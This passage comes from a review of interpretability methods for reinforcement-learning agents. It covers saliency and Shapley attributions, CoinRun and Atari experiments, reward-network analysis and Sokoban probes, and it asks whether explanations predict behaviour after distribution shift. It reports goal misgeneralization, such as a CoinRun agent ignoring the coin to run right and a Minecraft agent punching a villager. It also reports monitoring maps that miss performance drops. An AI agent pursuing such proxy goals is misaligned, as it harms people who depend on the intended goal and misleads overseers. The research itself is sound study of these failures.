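Their example is a vehicle whose route has two road signs. The first has an arrow to the right and shows 10 miles, and the second has an arrow to the left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle obeys the arrow and ignores the distance, so it turns right at the first sign with probability 1. The arrow alone is enough to predict this, but so is the distance, because only the first sign shows 10 miles. Without either, the predicted probability of a right turn is 0.5, since the vehicle turns right at one of the two signs. The arrow's attribution is therefore ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25. The distance also gets 0.25, although the vehicle never uses it.

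A common alternative mixes feature values freely, so the 10-mile distance can appear with either arrow. The results for turning right at the first sign are as follows.

| Known features | Average over visited states | Values mixed freely |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Arrow only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for the arrow** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
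| **Credit for the distance** | 0.25 | 0 |

Mixing correctly shows how the vehicle works, but it requires running the policy on a sign that points left and shows 10 miles, and the route has no such sign. Beechey and colleagues prefer the average over visited states, because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret.

Suppose the vehicle moves to a town where all four combinations of arrow and distance are equally common. The average over visited states now gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0 for the same sign. Only the other states in the average have changed, so a change in attributions after a shift does not prove that the agent is doing anything different.

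The old scores were also ambiguous, because a vehicle that ignored the arrows and turned right at 10 miles and left at 2 would have had the same scores on the original route. In the new town, the two vehicles would turn in opposite directions at half the signs.

Attributions for the critic are even less informative about actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that Shapley values of a value function explain its predictions and have no meaningful relation to the agent's behaviour or performance.

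### Why one map leaves other states open

Every attribution depends only on the network's outputs for a limited set of inputs. A gradient depends on the outputs for the frame and inputs very close to it, and occlusion on those for the frame and its blurred copies. An attribution map for a frame with the coin on the right is therefore compatible with any behaviour when the coin is on the left.

To conclude more than this, the reader must assume, for instance, that the network processes coins the same way wherever they appear. That may well be reasonable, since image networks usually apply the same filters across the whole screen. But later layers can treat left and right differently, and the map does not show whether they do.

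Attribution methods can also cause distribution shift themselves, even on training levels, because a blurred or half-covered frame is an unusual input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of altering the input and the model's training covered alterations of that kind. Methods that perturb the input fail this standard because their reference input (the blank or blurred version that stands for "nothing here") lies outside the training distribution.

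*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a remedy from Hooker and colleagues. They remove the highest-scoring features, retrain the model without them, and check whether accuracy falls more than it does after removing random features. Retraining an agent produces a new policy, so the test would show which features are useful for the task, but the original agent may use others.

A good result on a faithfulness test does not always settle which features drive the agent. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies trained policies that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. Disturbing the stop with the highest attribution changed the policy's next decision in about half of all steps. Three attribution methods scored within two percentage points of one another on this test but highlighted different groups of features. Some of the effect also did not depend on training, since one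 network changed its decision in 47% of steps after training and the same design with random weights did so in 27%.

### Testing claims drawn from Atari maps

Researchers have seldom checked the explanations they draw from saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

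Greydanus and colleagues concluded that their Pong agent had learned a precise series of moves that beat one predictable opponent. Their saliency maps were bright at the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even at the ball. They didn't test this conclusion directly by giving the agent a different opponent. Annasamy and Sycara ran a test of this kind on a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Their maps suggested that the agent was memorizing positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual path. The agent left the pellet uneaten and carried on as in training.

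Atrey and colleagues ran their own experiments in Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the state of the game and then redraws the screen to match. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and made three types of saliency map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a narrow tunnel through the wall, so the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The tunnel is bright in saliency maps, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if this were true, the tunnel should be equally bright wherever it is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter if it moved right and dimmer if it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not produce a matching pattern on that side.

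This is evidence against the idea that the agent attends to tunnels in general, but Atrey and colleagues measured only brightness on the maps, not where the agent sent the ball. Moving the bricks is also a distribution shift, and the agent may process an unfamiliar tunnel differently. Each map could then be faithful to its own frame, and the mistake would be generalizing from one tunnel to all tunnels.

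Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the maps, enemies seemed to Atrey and colleagues to become brighter as they came closer, which would suggest that the agent identifies nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this. In maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between distance and brightness was at most 0.3 in magnitude, and its sign differed from enemy to enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation almost vanished. Here too they measured brightness, not whether the agent escaped.

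Atrey and colleagues did measure performance when they tested the score display in Amidar. The score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to keep its place in a memorized route. They reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the type of tampering. But the display stayed about as bright as before. In the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

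Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are tools for exploring rather than explaining. The score experiment supports a slightly more favourable view, because the maps highlighted something the agent depended on, and altering the score would have revealed this. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent was doing well or badly, so someone monitoring them for a warning would have missed the drop in performance.

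### Learned reward functions

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) had more success, though with a different kind of network. When designers cannot write down the reward they want, they can train a network to predict it and use the network's output to train an agent. The paper looked for faults in such reward networks, ideally before any agent had learned from them.

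The researchers began with a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true rule finds the goal in the image before the move and checks whether the agent covers it in the image after the move. Gradient maps showed that the learned reward network relied mainly on the second image, so it was probably using a different rule. The researchers guessed that it gave 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. This rule gives the correct reward throughout training, because an agent that reaches the goal hides it from view.

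Tests on hand-made images largely confirmed the guess. When the researchers removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal, it gave about 0 to an agent standing on one of them. With many goals it gave a large negative number, which the simple rule had not predicted. Still, the maps had led to a specific rule that mostly predicted the network's output on images unlike any in its training, which few of the Atari claims had done.

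Michaud and colleagues then used the faulty network to train agents in a grid that always had two goals. These agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network's outputs were wrong, but they were about 0 on a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The best policy depends on how the rewards for different outcomes compare, and many distortions don't change that comparison. For example, multiplying every reward by ten would change all of the network's nonzero outputs but not the best policy. The maps helped predict that the reward network's output would change, but they could not show whether the change would affect an agent trained on it.

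The reward network's fault would matter in other environments. Michaud and colleagues describe a hypothetical object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The faulty network would reward the agent for touching the object, but the true reward would be zero.

A similar pattern appeared in Atari games. In Seaquest, the attribution maps were brightest at the score display, which changes at the moment the player scores. In Breakout, the maps were brightest at the ball, because the score display updates one step too late to be useful. Erasing the display made the Seaquest network's predictions much noisier but did not change the Breakout network's predictions, as expected from the maps.

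Yet with the display removed from Seaquest, an agent trained on the noisy learned reward still scored 540 points, 58% of the 934 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. With the display present, the scores were 712 and 1,746, so the first agent reached only 41% of the second's score. Michaud and colleagues give no error ranges, so the higher percentage without the display may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the noisier reward was worse for training.

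### The villager under the leaves

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) report a failure they found in the Minecraft agent VPT without using an attribution map. VPT has 250 million parameters and learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, then by reinforcement learning on the task of making a diamond pickaxe. It starts an episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping it for wood. The researchers replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes, using invisible blocks to keep the villager under the leaves. VPT went for the villager most of the time, and in roughly 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

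Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It could also be a perception error, if VPT is looking for wood as intended and mistakes the villager for a trunk. They give no rate for a villager standing in the open, so it is hard to know how much the leaves contributed. They also studied only one trained network.

The researchers got the idea for the experiment from the general knowledge that vision networks often recognize objects by spurious features. They first looked for villagers who happened to be standing under trees. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers, but the villagers ran away, so the researchers built a scene in which the villager could not move.

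Attention maps, which show how strongly the network draws on each earlier frame, suggested how VPT keeps track of a long task, a problem unrelated to villagers. VPT can look back only about six seconds but takes three to ten minutes to make the pickaxe. The maps showed that it relied mostly on the last three or four frames and on a few key moments, such as the message that appears after it crafts a stone pickaxe.

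Saliency maps gave a better clue. From a distance, they seemed to highlight a tree's leaves more than its trunk, which fits an agent that finds leaves and hits whatever is below them. This could have led someone to test the agent with a villager under leaves, but Jucys and colleagues used the maps as an additional check on hypotheses they already had. When the scene contained both a real tree and the villager under leaves, the maps were slightly brighter at the real tree, so few people would have predicted from them that the agent would kill the villager.

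### Why faithfulness scores need a random baseline

Instead of carrying old attributions over to a new setting, researchers can recompute them there and measure whether they are faithful. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, did this with text classifiers, not agents. They trained a language model called BERT to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, then tested it on reviews from other sources. Five attribution methods ranked the words in each review by importance. Two scores measured whether the top-ranked words, R, really mattered. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to its own prediction when it reads the text x, then

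sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R))

Sufficiency is high if the chosen words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if deleting them weakens it. Chrysostomou and Aletras rescaled both scores using the model's response to a blank input, and averaged each over four sizes of the chosen set, from 2% to 50% of the words.

They expected the attributions to be less faithful on unfamiliar text. In many cases the faithfulness scores rose instead, but scores for randomly chosen words often rose too. The table shows some results for a model trained on Yelp reviews. "Scaled attention" multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients, and DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation on a blank input.

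| Test text | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Sufficiency: random words | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (as in training) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SST (single sentences) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The sufficiency of scaled attention rises from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but its lead over random words falls from 0.09 to 0.04. DeepLift's comprehensiveness rises on both unfamiliar sources, while its lead over random words stays at 0.04. Random words show the same rise as DeepLift, so the rise reflects the model's greater sensitivity to any deletion.

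Some attribution methods did worse than picking words at random. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend relying on an attribution method in a new domain only if it beats the random baseline there, which scaled attention did in every test.

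The same precaution makes sense for agents. If an agent becomes erratic in a shifted game, blurring almost any part of the screen may change its action, so almost any attribution map will seem faithful. Comparing the map with a random one would reveal this problem, but even if the map did clearly better, that would be evidence of faithfulness, not of predictive validity.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to test how faithful attributions are for agents in shifted environments. A related paper, *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026), attributes a loss of performance to particular time steps rather than to parts of the input. It takes an agent that does well in a simulator but worse in the real environment, then replays the real episode with the simulator's version of selected steps swapped in. It attributes the loss to the steps where a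 swap restores the lost reward.

In one test, a Pong agent scored 21 in the simulator but only 15 in an environment where the screen went black at 15 moments. Only two of the blackouts caused the lower score, and their effect appeared more than 50 steps later. Comparing images from the two environments would have flagged all 15 blackouts equally. Li and colleagues report that their method locates such errors much better than earlier methods in several collections of environments, including Procgen. But the method needs a recording of the agent's run in the new environment, so it can diagnose a failure there but cannot predict one from training alone.

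## What happened to the explanations of the CoinRun agent when the coin was moved?

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges saws, enemies and lava, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the right end. Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on this game and in 2020 published a detailed explanation of the agent, along with its network's parameters. A year later, other researchers ran the same network on levels where they had moved the coin. Few published agents allow such a direct comparison between an explanation made before a distribution shift and the agent's behaviour after it.

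### Explaining the critic in training

The agent sees one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory. A single image would not show which way it is moving, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades give its horizontal and vertical speed. The image passes through five layers of visual filters and then through layers that combine information from the whole screen. The final layer produces nine action scores and the critic's value estimate. Only the coin earns a reward, so this estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level, reduced by 0.1% for every step it still needs.

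Hilton and colleagues explained the value estimate through the third layer of filters, because they found it much harder to interpret the others. They used a method called integrated gradients, which scales the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and tracks how the estimate V responds. If Aᵢ is the activation of unit i, then

contribution of unit i = Aᵢ × (average of ∂V/∂Aᵢ on the way up)

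The contributions add up to the difference between the estimate for the frame and the estimate with the whole layer switched off.

One frame produces thousands of contributions, too many to read. The researchers collected them from a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. They labelled each pattern by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. One pattern corresponded to coins, and others to saws or enemies moving left. Their interface coloured these objects on a recording of the game to show which ones raised the critic's estimate ("good news") and which lowered it. On ordinary levels, the coin raised the estimate.

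The 2020 analysis also contained hints of what would happen later. Coins had never appeared in the left half of the screen, because the game keeps the agent in the centre and the agent always approached the coin from the left. The coin pattern also responded strongly to the speed square when its shade meant the agent was moving right at full speed. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. The jump was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

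### Testing the explanation by damaging the agent

If a pattern really detects saws, removing it should make the agent run into saws and change little else. Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the network. Let v be the pattern's direction among the layer's 32 channels. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures. For comparison, they also ran the original agent in a game with invisible saws.

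| Agent | Failed at a saw | At an enemy moving left | At an enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits caused many more failures, mostly at the hazard each edit targeted. Failures at right-moving enemies also rose in the third row, perhaps because enemies can turn round. Making the saws invisible caused about two and a half times as many failures as the saw edit, so the edit was incomplete and the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

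This is much stronger evidence than most saliency maps have. It is also evidence about behaviour, because the actor and critic share the edited layer. For saws and enemies, patterns found by explaining the critic also mattered for the actor.

However, the published edits covered only hazards, not the coin. Removing the coin pattern would also have been a weak test on ordinary levels, because the coin is off screen for most of a level. An agent that seeks the coin has to run right until it comes into view, and an agent that only runs right would reach the coin without seeing it.

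### Moving the coin

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, put the coin at a random accessible place in each level (jbkjr is the username of Jack Koch). Agents they had trained themselves generally ignored it and ran to the end. They then tried Hilton and colleagues' published agent, which did the same unless it bumped into the coin by accident. It could still cope with the obstacles, so this was goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

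They report no success rate for the 2020 agent, but a rate would have been hard to interpret. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with a newly trained agent, which got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The 59.13% is therefore weak evidence that the trained agent was pursuing coins. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues also replicated the result, with an agent that typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

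jbkjr and Langosco next applied the 2020 interface to the shifted levels. The coin now generally made no positive contribution to the critic's estimate. When they recomputed the patterns from these levels, they no longer found a single pattern for coins. Several patterns included many coins, some of them mixed with saws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco call these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was evidently sensitive to coins in some way. They also followed the value estimate through one complete run. It may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view.

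The agent ignored the moved coin, and the recomputed attributions no longer assigned credit to it. The attributions therefore seemed to match the agent's behaviour, but the contributions might have changed for reasons unrelated to the coin's position.

### Hilton's objections

Hilton replied in the comments on the post. He had no doubt that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the new attributions.

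Hilton and colleagues trained their agent on the original version of CoinRun, while jbkjr and Langosco built their levels from the later Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares. The agent therefore faced a change of version as well as a moved coin. The change of version could matter a good deal for the coin pattern, which had responded to a speed square as well as to coins. It matters less for the behaviour, because jbkjr and Langosco's own agents, which were trained and tested on the Procgen version, also ignored the coin.

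Hilton also pointed out that they had used the shifted levels both to find the patterns and to compute the contributions. The factorization keeps only the most important patterns, so the old coin pattern might still have contributed a little to the estimate but been too weak to be kept.

Even if the coin's contribution really had fallen, the fall could have two causes, because a contribution is an activation multiplied by the estimate's sensitivity to it. The network might detect a moved coin less strongly, or it might detect the coin just as well while the later layers give it less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of the two.

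Finally, he argued that the labels can mislead, because researchers label a pattern by looking only at the images that activate it most. In the 2020 analysis, every example image for one pattern contained a saw, yet the pattern often responded to platforms with no saw nearby. Similarly, a pattern may give coins only a small weight even if its example images are full of them.

These objections suggest four controls.

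| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Move the coin in the original version of the game | Whether the missing speed squares caused any of the change |
| Find the patterns on ordinary levels and compute their contributions on shifted ones | Whether the old coin pattern still contributes, but weakly |
| Measure the coin pattern's activation and the estimate's sensitivity to it separately | Whether the network detects the coin less or makes less use of it |
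| Look at typical images for each pattern as well as the strongest | Whether the "mixed" patterns respond mainly to coins or to something else |

Nobody answered Hilton in the comments, and no later publication appears to report any of these controls for the 2020 agent, although its parameters and the analysis code are public. The reason the agent's attributions changed therefore remains unknown.

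The closest later evidence comes from other agents. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on shifted CoinRun levels to decide when an expert should take over from a misgeneralizing agent. A controller that received the screen image as input called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller that received only the activations in the agent's penultimate layer called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. This evidence is indirect, because a controller may not use all the information it receives, and the result does not cover earlier layers. But it would fit a network that detects coins in its early layers and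 discards that information before choosing an action.

### What the critic responded to

The 2021 post accompanied a paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), which became *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* in 2022. For that version, the researchers measured the critic's output directly, using their own agents. They trained and tested these agents on Procgen levels, so the difference between game versions did not arise.

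Koch and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the average value estimates. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This approach avoids most of Hilton's objections because it uses no patterns or labels. Coins could still raise the estimate in some frames and lower it in others without changing the average.

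A critic estimates how much reward this particular actor will collect, and this actor often jumps over the coin, so it is not obvious that the critic should assign a high value to a coin in the middle of a level. The high estimate at the end of the level is more clearly a mistake, because the agent will get no reward if the coin is behind it and it keeps jumping against the wall.

Koch and colleagues also made gradient maps of the critic, which score individual pixels instead of units in a hidden layer. The end wall was at least as prominent as the coin, and it stood out on both training and shifted levels. Someone who saw these maps before the shift would have had reason to suspect that the wall mattered. But the maps couldn't have settled the question, because the signs of the scores were hard to interpret (saws sometimes seemed to raise the critic's estimate). The researchers therefore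 considered only the size of each score, and concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

The 2020 interface gave a different impression, perhaps partly because of how it summarized the network. Hilton and colleagues found 16 patterns in the layer's activations, including long walls. Their published example explained the value estimate with four patterns, which included the coin but not long walls. Reducing thousands of contributions to a few patterns makes them readable, but it can hide the feature that matters after a shift. However, the two teams studied different agents, so the 2020 critic may simply have relied more on the coin.

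### The actor goes through the wall

So far, the actor and critic seem to agree, since both favour the end of the level over the coin. Koch and colleagues revealed a difference by making the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor with the same preference would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

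The critic's proxy goal was therefore something like "reach the wall", while the actor's was "move right". The explanation "it goes to the end of the level" had replaced "it seeks the coin", but it also needed correcting after one more shift. Even "move right" has been shown to describe the actor only in the situations tested. Training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin, so the actor had never gone beyond the wall or had any reason to stop.

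The forecast "the agent stays where the critic's estimate is highest" was wrong every time, and the baseline "it keeps moving right, as in training" was correct every time, so the forecast's predictive validity is 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible score. The researchers chose this test to separate the two outputs, so the score does not measure how often they disagree in ordinary levels.

It may seem odd that two outputs of one network can disagree like this, but the architecture allows it. In Hilton and colleagues' agent, the value estimate and the action scores are all weighted sums of the same 512 numbers, h, plus constants. If the appearance of a coin changes h by Δh, then

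change in value = w_V · Δh

change in preference for right over left = (w_right − w_left) · Δh

where each w is the list of weights leading to one output. The value weights and the action weights are separate parameters, so a coin can raise the value and leave the choice between right and left as it was.

The actor and critic also need different information. With a discount of 0.1% per step, an agent certain to succeed should have a value of about 0.74 at 300 steps from the coin and 0.90 at 100 steps, though the best action may be "right" in both places. The critic needs landmarks that show how close the end is, and a coin is a good one, but the actor may have no use for them. The coin could therefore raise the value estimate because it shows that the end is near, even if the agent is not aiming for it.

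Other work on Procgen agents supports this general point. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the features needed for a good policy are not enough to predict value accurately. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that had a separate network for each. With separate networks, the actor's activations at two successive steps carried more information about the action taken between them and less about each other. The critic's activations showed the opposite change.

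### Which step failed?

The 2020 attributions indicated that the coin raised the critic's estimate on ordinary levels. The later experiments do not show that this was false, because the recomputed attributions came from different levels and the 2022 measurements came from different agents. The claim is less well supported than the one about saws, because nobody has published an edit of the coin pattern, but it may well have been a faithful account of the frames it covered.

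It doesn't follow that a coin raises the estimate wherever it is. Hilton and colleagues had noticed part of the problem when they found that some contributions had an unexpected sign. They suspected this was because certain features always occur together, such as the coin and a long wall at the end of a level. They imagined a critic whose estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. It could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The table adds two more critics that behave identically in training.

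| How the critic works | Coin and wall together (training) | Contribution credited to the coin in training | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for the coin, +1 for the wall | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 for the coin, −1 for the wall | +2 | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| +2 only if both are in view | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 for the wall, nothing for the coin | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Attribution narrows the options, because it gives the coin different credit in several of these critics even though their estimates are the same. But a critic that adds 1 point for each object and one that adds points only when both are present give the coin the same credit in training, since integrated gradients divides a joint effect equally. When the coin is away from the wall, it still adds a point in the first critic but nothing in the second. Both training attributions are faithful, but they don't show which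 will happen. The recomputed attributions for the 2020 agent would fit a critic that needs both objects, if the missing speed squares did not cause the change. The 2022 measurements fit a critic that responds to the wall alone.

Concluding that "the agent seeks the coin" also requires assuming that the actor goes wherever the critic's estimate is higher. This assumption failed for Koch and colleagues' agents, as the permeable wall shows. Michaud and colleagues found a similar gap between their learned reward function and the agents trained on it.

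*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test that clarifies the difference between valuing an outcome and seeking it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed. Going by the behaviour that Shah and colleagues reported, the ordinary CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because it would run to the end either way. An agent trained with coins in varied positions did intend to get it, because it would no longer run to the end if a coin were placed directly in front of it. The test depends only on what the actor would do, so a value estimate cannot show whether the agent intends an outcome.

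The main error was the inference drawn from the attributions, which Hilton and colleagues did not make. They described how the network computed its value estimate and tested the role of hazards, but made no prediction about levels with the coin elsewhere. Readers can easily mistake "the coin is good news" for "the agent wants the coin". For the 2020 agent, we can't say which assumption failed. Its critic may have stopped responding to the coin once it was moved, its actor's choices may never have depended on coins, or both.

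Explaining the actor directly would remove one of these assumptions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) did this with a different agent, locating representations of the goal inside the policy network and editing the network's activations to steer the agent. Hilton and colleagues' interface could also compute contributions to an action score instead of the value estimate. But on ordinary levels, it would still not have shown how the actor treats a coin it has already passed.

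## Do concept probes still read the same concept?

The attributions in the CoinRun study started from one of the network's outputs. A concept probe starts instead from a concept a person has chosen, such as "coin near", so it can find information the agent has but is not acting on. That might help predict the agent's behaviour elsewhere. But like any classifier, a probe can learn the wrong thing from its labelled examples.

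### Building a probe

To build a probe for "coin near", a researcher runs the trained agent through many levels and records the activations of one layer at each step. Call this list of numbers h. The researcher labels each recording 1 if a coin was near and 0 if not, and then fits

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that a coin is near. The agent's own parameters stay fixed throughout. The researcher then tests the probe on recordings that were not used to fit it.

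To find out whether the agent uses the information, the researcher can steer the agent by adding a multiple of w to h while it plays, which raises p, and watch whether it behaves as if a coin were near. An equally large push in a random direction is a useful control, because any big disturbance can change behaviour.

Suppose that h contains two numbers. The first is 1 when a coin is near and 0 otherwise. The second is 2 when a wall is near and 0 otherwise, because walls are larger and produce a stronger signal. In training the coin always stands beside the wall, so h is always (1, 2) or (0, 0). Many choices of w fit these recordings equally well. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, which makes the probe use both numbers but give more weight to the stronger signal. The probe might end up with w = (1.6, 3.2) and b = −4.

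| Situation | h | w · h + b | Probability of "coin near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall near (training) | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Neither near (training) | (0, 0) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Only the coin near | (1, 0) | −2.4 | 0.08 |
| Only the wall near | (0, 2) | 2.4 | 0.92 |

The probe is right every time in training. Once somebody moves the coin away from the wall, the probe misses the coin and falsely detects one beside every bare wall. The network has not changed, and a probe with w = (8, 0) would have been right in all four situations.

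Steering would not expose this mistake. Adding w to h raises both numbers, so even an agent that responds only to walls would change its behaviour. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the agent's representation of coins controls what it does.

### Telling the failures apart

In this example the probe learned a correlate, something that accompanied the concept in training. Two other problems are possible, and each of the three needs its own test. The network may represent the concept with different activations in the new levels, which can make the probe fail. Or the probe may still read the concept correctly after the agent has stopped acting on it.

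| What went wrong | Test | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a correlate | Keep the concept fixed and vary the suspected correlate | The probe's output follows the correlate |
| The network represents the concept differently | Fit a new probe on shifted levels, and try many probes fitted only on training levels | The new probe works on shifted levels, but none of the others does |
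| The concept no longer governs behaviour | Steer along w on training levels and on shifted levels | The probe reads correctly on both, but steering works only on training levels |

Fitting a new probe cannot by itself show why the old one failed, because the new probe would succeed whether the old one had learned a correlate of the concept or the network had changed how it represents the concept. If the new probe also fails, that layer may no longer represent the concept, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

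For goal misgeneralization, the most worrying case is an agent that still detects the coin but ignores it. A probe would correctly indicate that a coin was near as the agent ran past. Hilton similarly distinguished how strongly the CoinRun network detects a coin from how much its later layers use that detection.

### Reading an agent's plans in Sokoban

Some of the best evidence on probes in game agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) investigates whether an agent trained on the game forms plans even though its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with. The agent has three layers, and the memory in each consists of 32 channels, which are grids of numbers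 laid out like the board.

The researchers probed every square for two concepts: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". Each of the simplest probes received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, which left it little scope to work out a plan by itself. Probes trained on activations did far better than probes trained on the raw board, which suggests that the agent had already worked out its future moves.

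They then tried to steer the agent towards the long route in levels that also offered a short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. When the routes were for the agent itself, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in about 30% of attempts, with wide variation. When the routes were for a box, steering succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

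Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand, so steering worked on layouts that the level generator had not produced, although these layouts were simple. They also show plans decoded from more unusual levels, including some with extra boxes and some with walls that appear and disappear. The agent seems to adapt its plan to the new layout. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often the probes remain accurate.

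Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, applied similar probes to an agent of the same design on difficult levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To steer, they made the smallest change to the activations that would bring the probe's score up to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + w · max(0, α − w · h) / ‖w‖²

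This made the agent push a box in the chosen direction 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the chosen push would have trapped the box, and the agent tended not to make such pushes. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

The probe for the agent's own movements read future moves fairly well, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100 compared with 86 for the box probe. (F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.) But steering with it worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count. So a probe can read a concept that has little influence on the agent's next action, even without a distribution shift.

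Bush and colleagues had steered the agent's path much more successfully, but they used levels with two clear routes, changed several squares at once, and kept doing so as the agent moved. A probe that fails to steer in one experiment may therefore succeed in another.

### What a mechanistic account adds

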